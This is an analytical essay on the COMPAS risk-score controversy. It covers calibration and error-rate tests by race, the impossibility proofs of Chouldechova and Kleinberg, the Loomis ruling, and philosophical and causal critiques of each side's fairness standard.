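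Rudin and colleagues suggested that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, they tried to predict the rest of each score with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506 in one of their better models. But the models predicted poorly either way, and the researchers present the conclusion as a hypothesis. They also replicated ProPublica's large race coefficient in their own regression. Their results weaken ProPublica's inference from that coefficient but don't show that the true effect of race is zero.

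Northpointe's response to this work did not settle how COMPAS uses age. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) recounts that the company said the researchers had mistaken an "informal description" for a complete technical one, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how variables were transformed. The researchers replied that the description was an equation. They also credited ProPublica with publishing its data and code, without which they could not have found what they considered flaws in its analysis.

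### Does a score predict the same thing for both groups?

Flores and colleagues reversed ProPublica's regression. They used the score to predict reoffending and tested whether adding race improved the prediction, a method psychologists use to check educational and employment exams for bias. If people with the same score reoffend at a higher rate in one group, the test underpredicts that group's risk. Their sample was the 5,278 black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression file.

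Before running the regressions, they compared how often people at each risk level reoffended.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29% | 53% | 73% |
| Black | 35% | 56% | 75% |

The rates rise steeply with the risk level in both groups, and they are higher for black defendants at every level.

When the researchers controlled only for age and sex, black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of reoffending of white defendants. Once they added the COMPAS score, the odds ratio fell to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. The interaction between race and score was not significant either, so a one-point increase in score predicted about the same change in the odds of reoffending for both groups. The researchers also found no significant race term for violent offences, and concluded that there was "no evidence of racial bias".

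Hamilton ran a similar test on the same number of defendants from the same data, but did not control for age and sex. The odds ratio for black defendants was then 1.14, which was statistically significant. Hamilton's test more directly addresses whether a score means the same thing for both groups, and it follows the method that Northpointe's report called standard but did not carry out. Controlling for age narrows the question, because people of different ages with the same COMPAS score can have different risks. Both results suggest that if COMPAS misjudged black defendants relative to white defendants with the same score, it underestimated how often they would be arrested.

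The test could detect bias in these data. Among defendants with the same score, age and race, women's odds of reoffending were 0.61 times men's, so COMPAS substantially overpredicted women's risk. ProPublica had found a similar problem, with 47.5% of high-risk women reoffending within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men. Northpointe offers a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward did not use it.

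The reanalysis is better evidence about what individual scores mean than Northpointe's comparison of two large groups. However, it does not fully test calibration, because the regression assumes a regular relationship between score and risk instead of checking each score from 1 to 10 separately. It also used the two-year data, which included too many reoffenders. Correcting that error widened the racial gap in positive predictive values, so the race term might also be larger in corrected data.

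Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. They said Northpointe had developed the general and violence scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided, not for defendants awaiting trial. If so, this criticizes Broward's use of the software more than ProPublica, which studied the people the county was scoring. Angwin responded to the reanalysis with a marked-up copy of the article, *Pro Publica comments on "False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses"*.

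### The error ProPublica conceded

Northpointe found one mistake that ProPublica acknowledged without qualification. The file for the survival analysis divided some people's follow-up into several intervals so that the model could leave out time they spent in custody. These intervals should not overlap, or the model will count some days twice. If one covers days 0 to 100, for example, the next has to start after day 100.

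ProPublica found overlapping intervals for four of the 10,985 people in its analysis of the violence score. It said that it regretted the errors and that removing the four cases would not change the results.

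## Could both sides be right, and which standard should count?

Both sides were right about the rates they chose to compare. Late in 2016, several groups of researchers proved that an imperfect score cannot pass both tests when one group reoffends more often than the other. The proofs explained the disagreement but could not settle which test a court should care about.

### Why the two standards conflict

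Chouldechova derived an identity that holds at any cut point. It links the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last term, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders rated higher-risk. The middle term is the number of wrong higher-risk ratings for every right one, so multiplying by it gives the number of wrong higher-risk ratings per reoffender. The first term is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, so multiplying by it gives the share of non-reoffenders rated higher-risk.

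ProPublica's Broward counts give these values:

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.45 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.23 |

If COMPAS had worked equally well for both groups, with a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37 for each, the false positive rates would still have been 0.43 for black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants. Only the base rates differ in this calculation, so they account for the entire gap of about 17 percentage points.

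Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a separate theorem that covers the whole range of scores instead of one cut point, and calibration instead of predictive parity. They treat a score as a probability, so calibration requires that 60% of the people who score 0.6 in each group reoffend. They also require non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

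If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of non-reoffenders and y is that of reoffenders, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). Two groups with different values of p can therefore have the same x and y only when y is 1 and x is 0. Every reoffender then scores 1 and every non-reoffender scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

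Even when base rates are equal, a score that meets all three conditions may be useless to a judge, because giving everyone the same score would meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds. The theorem applies to human judgments as well as software.

### What the proofs leave open

Neither proof implies that the gap in false positive rates had to be as large as it was in Broward. With the same base rates but a better tool, for which 90% of higher-risk people and 10% of low-risk people reoffended in both groups, the false positive rates would be 11% for black defendants and 6% for white defendants. The gap would be 5 percentage points instead of 21. Weak prediction therefore added to the gap that Northpointe had called a natural consequence of unbiased scoring.

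Meeting Northpointe's standard more exactly would have widened the gap in false positive rates. Suppose that in both groups, 62% of people rated higher risk and 32% of people rated low risk had reoffended, matching the combined averages. COMPAS would then have had to rate 65% of black defendants and 25% of white defendants as higher risk, giving false positive rates of 51% and 16%. On these figures, the actual gap was smaller because COMPAS did not fully meet Northpointe's standard.

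Chouldechova calculated that if black defendants had the same positive predictive value and false positive rate as white defendants, their false negative rate would have to rise from 28% to about 70%, so most black reoffenders would have low-risk ratings. She suggested that it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a higher cut point for black defendants.

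Mathematics cannot settle whether any of these trades is worth making. Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not recommending how to resolve conflicts between definitions of fairness.

### How the dispute changed in 2016

A court had to address the controversy before the proofs appeared. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that the judge's use of a COMPAS score violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him on July 13, five days after the date on Northpointe's rebuttal.

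The court cited ProPublica's finding that COMPAS was more likely to misjudge black defendants as higher risk. It noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis, but said that ProPublica's study and others raised concerns about how the risk factors correlate with race. In a footnote, the court said it was "not in a position to evaluate or opine on" the reliability of the research. It also cited *Machine Bias* for the claim that COMPAS predicts better for white offenders, although ProPublica's own Broward figures showed almost no difference in accuracy.

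The court let judges keep using the scores, with limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Presentence reports must also carry written warnings, including that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. Read literally, that warning is about the share of each group rated higher risk, which neither side used as its standard. In Broward, that share was 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants.

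ProPublica emphasized the warnings in the ruling, while equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* emphasized that the court had unanimously allowed COMPAS to remain in use.

In October, the Washington Post published *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016), which recast the argument as a conflict between two definitions of fairness. The researchers compared how often black and white defendants with the same score reoffended. Among people who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended, and the rates were also roughly equal at the other nine scores. The researchers presented this similarity, known as calibration, as Northpointe's argument, although Northpointe's report had not tested it. Chouldechova, in a paper posted the same month, also found approximate calibration. She credited Flores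 and colleagues with the calibration argument and Northpointe with predictive parity. Both analyses used the two-year data, which Barenstein later found included too many reoffenders.

The Post article explained without algebra why equally reliable ratings produce unequal false positive rates when base rates differ. But the researchers did not think this excused the disparity. They suggested that courts consider replacing money bail with something less harmful, such as electronic monitoring, so that a wrong rating would not put anyone in jail.

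ProPublica reported the new research on December 30 in Angwin and Larson's article *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. They wrote that the bias arose "inevitably from the test's design". This puts too much of the blame on COMPAS, since any imperfect method with equal predictive values would have the same problem when base rates differ. They also repeated ProPublica's earlier mistake about denominators. White defendants labeled low risk were less likely to face new charges than black defendants with similar scores, but Angwin and Larson wrote that the white defendants were far more likely to.

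Angwin and Larson also described a way to reinterpret the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. Chouldechova had found that, under this reinterpretation, the share of higher-risk ratings that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. But if the false positive rate for black defendants fell to 23%, the identity implies that their false negative rate rose to about 51%, so roughly 960 black reoffenders would have low-risk ratings, up from 532.

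Northpointe declined to comment on the research, and Broward officials said they had changed nothing about how they used the scores.

### The case against equal error rates

One objection to ProPublica's standard is that error rates depend on the whole spread of risk within a group. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel developed this objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). A judge who applies the same rule to everyone, detaining all those above a certain level of risk, will still produce different false positive rates in two groups if one has more people at high risk.

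Equalizing the false positive rates in Broward would require different cut points for black and white defendants. The rate for white defendants is 23% at a cut point of 5. For black defendants it is 34% at a cut point of 6 and 16% at 8, so the closest match is probably near 7. A black defendant and a white defendant could then both score 6, with about the same chance of rearrest, but only the white defendant would count as higher risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered a similar scheme in the Post and said people would see it as a violation of equal treatment.

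A false positive rate can also fall without helping anyone. Suppose Broward's police had arrested another 1,637 black residents on minor charges, COMPAS had rated them all low risk, and none had reoffended. The same 805 black defendants would still have been wrongly rated higher-risk, but COMPAS would have been fairer by ProPublica's measure, because the false positive rate for black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%, matching the rate for white defendants.

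The philosopher Robert Long went further in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), arguing that equal false positive rates are morally irrelevant. Brian Hedden, also a philosopher, supported a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). People are randomly assigned to two rooms, and each person has a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. A program predicts heads for every coin labeled above 50%. It ignores the rooms and uses the best information anyone could have, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to the people in either one.

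Yet its results can differ between rooms, as these invented numbers show:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 at 80%, 50 at 30% | 50 at 60%, 50 at 30% |
| Expected false positive rate | 10 of 45 (22%) | 20 of 55 (36%) |
| Expected false negative rate | 15 of 55 (27%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Expected positive predictive value | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The example is convincing about what fairness does not require in principle, but it applies less directly to COMPAS. COMPAS has to estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending from a questionnaire and an arrest record, whereas in the example the true chance is written on a label. The example also assigns people to rooms at random, and race is not randomly assigned.

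This is also a problem for Northpointe, because the program fails predictive parity as well as error-rate balance. Hedden concluded that, of the standards he considered, only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness. That helps Northpointe against ProPublica, but it does not support the standard in Northpointe's own report.

### The case for comparing error rates anyway

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defended a more modest role for error rates. She argued that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does next. That depends on how the system balances the harm of treating a harmless person as dangerous against the harm of treating a dangerous person as harmless.

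Hellman therefore compared the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward, COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among black defendants, or about 1.5 to 1. Among white defendants it produced 349 and 461, or about 0.8 to 1. Most errors for black defendants were thus false positives, which harm the defendant, while most errors for white defendants were false negatives, which put the public at risk.

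The coin program also produces unequal ratios (10 to 15 in one room and 20 to 15 in the other), so an unequal ratio cannot prove unfairness. Hellman treated it only as a reason to suspect unfairness and investigate. That view fits the Broward evidence better than concluding that COMPAS is biased or that it is not.

She also argued that more accurate tools would reduce the problem, and that the law leaves more room to use race for this purpose than many people assume. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, discuss her view that using a different cut point for each racial group would be disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of race, but that scoring the groups on separate "tracks" is not.

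Chouldechova calculated how a gap in false positive rates could affect penalties. Suppose a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a higher-risk rating and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If penalties run from 0 to 12 months, Broward's gap means that black defendants who will not reoffend get about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who will not reoffend.

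Differences in criminal records explain part of this gap, but apparently not all. Among non-reoffenders, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk rating. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and type of charge, their odds were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining gap could reflect COMPAS inputs missing from the data, but the defendants affected would be penalised either way.

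This argument depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so a high score may benefit the person who receives it. A higher false positive rate would then mean more people received services they did not need, which is much less serious than being jailed unnecessarily.

Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who had proposed equal error rates as a definition of nondiscrimination, told ProPublica that without that requirement, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

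### Looking beyond both measures

Some critics think this debate is too narrow. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people before trial because of what they might do is controversial whatever their race. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge the score. Both objections remain even if the error rates match or the score is calibrated.

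Narayanan regards error rates as meaningful, but only as a diagnostic that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, never as a target for the software.

Ben Green reached a related conclusion in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). He argued that the mathematical conflict looks inescapable because researchers consider only the moment of prediction. Reformers could instead address the social conditions that make base rates differ, or reduce the harm that follows from a high score. The Post's suggestion about electronic monitoring is an example of reducing that harm.

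These arguments are persuasive about priorities, but they don't remove the choice Broward faced. A county that keeps using risk scores still has to decide what counts as higher risk, and each cutoff distributes mistakes differently. Green's approach makes that choice matter less by making mistakes less harmful.

### If the arrests are biased

Northpointe's defence relies on the difference in base rates, and biased policing could have produced part of that difference. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often black defendants commit crimes relative to white defendants.

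Suppose 60% of both groups are rearrested at a score of 7, but police catch 90% of black reoffenders and only 75% of white ones. About 67% of the black defendants and 80% of the white defendants would then have committed new crimes, even though they have the same score. If those catch rates held for all defendants, overall rearrest rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants would imply reoffending rates of 57% and 52%. This would remove most of the difference in base rates that makes the two standards incompatible.

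Those catch rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones in Broward. There is some national evidence that the problem exists. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and about 19% of property crimes, so a lot of offending is missing from the data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites a meta-analysis that found police more likely to arrest black suspects than white ones. It also cites evidence that black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but that police arrest black people for possession about twice as often. The disparity is probably easiest to see in drug offences, so applying the same ratio to burglary or assault would be risky.

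The objection weakens Northpointe's conclusion more than its arithmetic. COMPAS may still predict arrests about equally well for both groups, but Northpointe can't treat the difference in base rates as a neutral fact that explains away the gap in false positives. The objection also applies to ProPublica's figures, since they count arrests too.

### A causal estimate of racial bias

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, which Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai published in the Indiana Law Journal in June 2025, tries to get past the argument over standards. They ask whether being black causes a person to receive a higher score, and they use three methods to compare black people with otherwise similar people of other races:

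- Weighting gives more influence to people whose characteristics are underrepresented in their group. If the black group is younger, for example, young black people count for less.
- Matching pairs similar people and discards those without a good match.
- A causal forest uses many decision trees to sort people into similar sets, then compares scores within each set.

The estimate was 0.190 with weighting, 0.124 to 0.176 with three versions of matching, and 0.124 with the causal forest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret these estimates to mean that scores are 12% to 19% higher for black people, and conclude that race itself raises the score.

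That conclusion holds only if the comparison includes everything else that affects the score and differs by race. The article says it controls for criminal history, but its list of variables, which includes sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, has no measure of it. COMPAS relies heavily on criminal history, so the estimates may simply reflect differences in arrest records. Using the same methods, the estimated effect of being married is about −0.31, far larger than the effect of race. A plausible explanation is that married people have shorter records, which the comparison does not account for.

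The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The data have 60,789 rows, divided equally among the scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear, so the estimates appear to combine three predictions. The article describes the result as a difference in risk scores in one place and as a difference in recidivism rates in another. An estimate of 0.19 is less than a fifth of a point if the outcome is the score from 1 to 10, but it is 19 percentage points, which would be a large effect, if the outcome is whether someone has a higher-risk rating.

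Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that software like COMPAS amplifies the bias in its training data. They could not test COMPAS itself, so they trained a stand-in model on ProPublica's files. By their measure, Black people were 48% as likely as others to have a favorable rating in the original data and 38% as likely in the model's predictions. But the ratings in those files are the output of COMPAS, not the data Northpointe used to build it. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a second model imitates COMPAS, but not whether COMPAS amplified any bias in the arrest data used to build it.

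They argue more broadly that making a tool fairer need not make it less accurate at predicting crime, because arrests are a poor measure of crime. That could be true, but the files contain no better measure to test it against. One of their adjusted models had to give favorable ratings to black people and others at nearly the same rate. It put 607 of 621 black people and 614 of 623 others in the same category, which is close to the useless solution Kleinberg and colleagues had described, in which everyone gets the same score. A second model, designed to equalize error rates, was less extreme. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 69% for black people and rose from 80% to 82% for everyone else.
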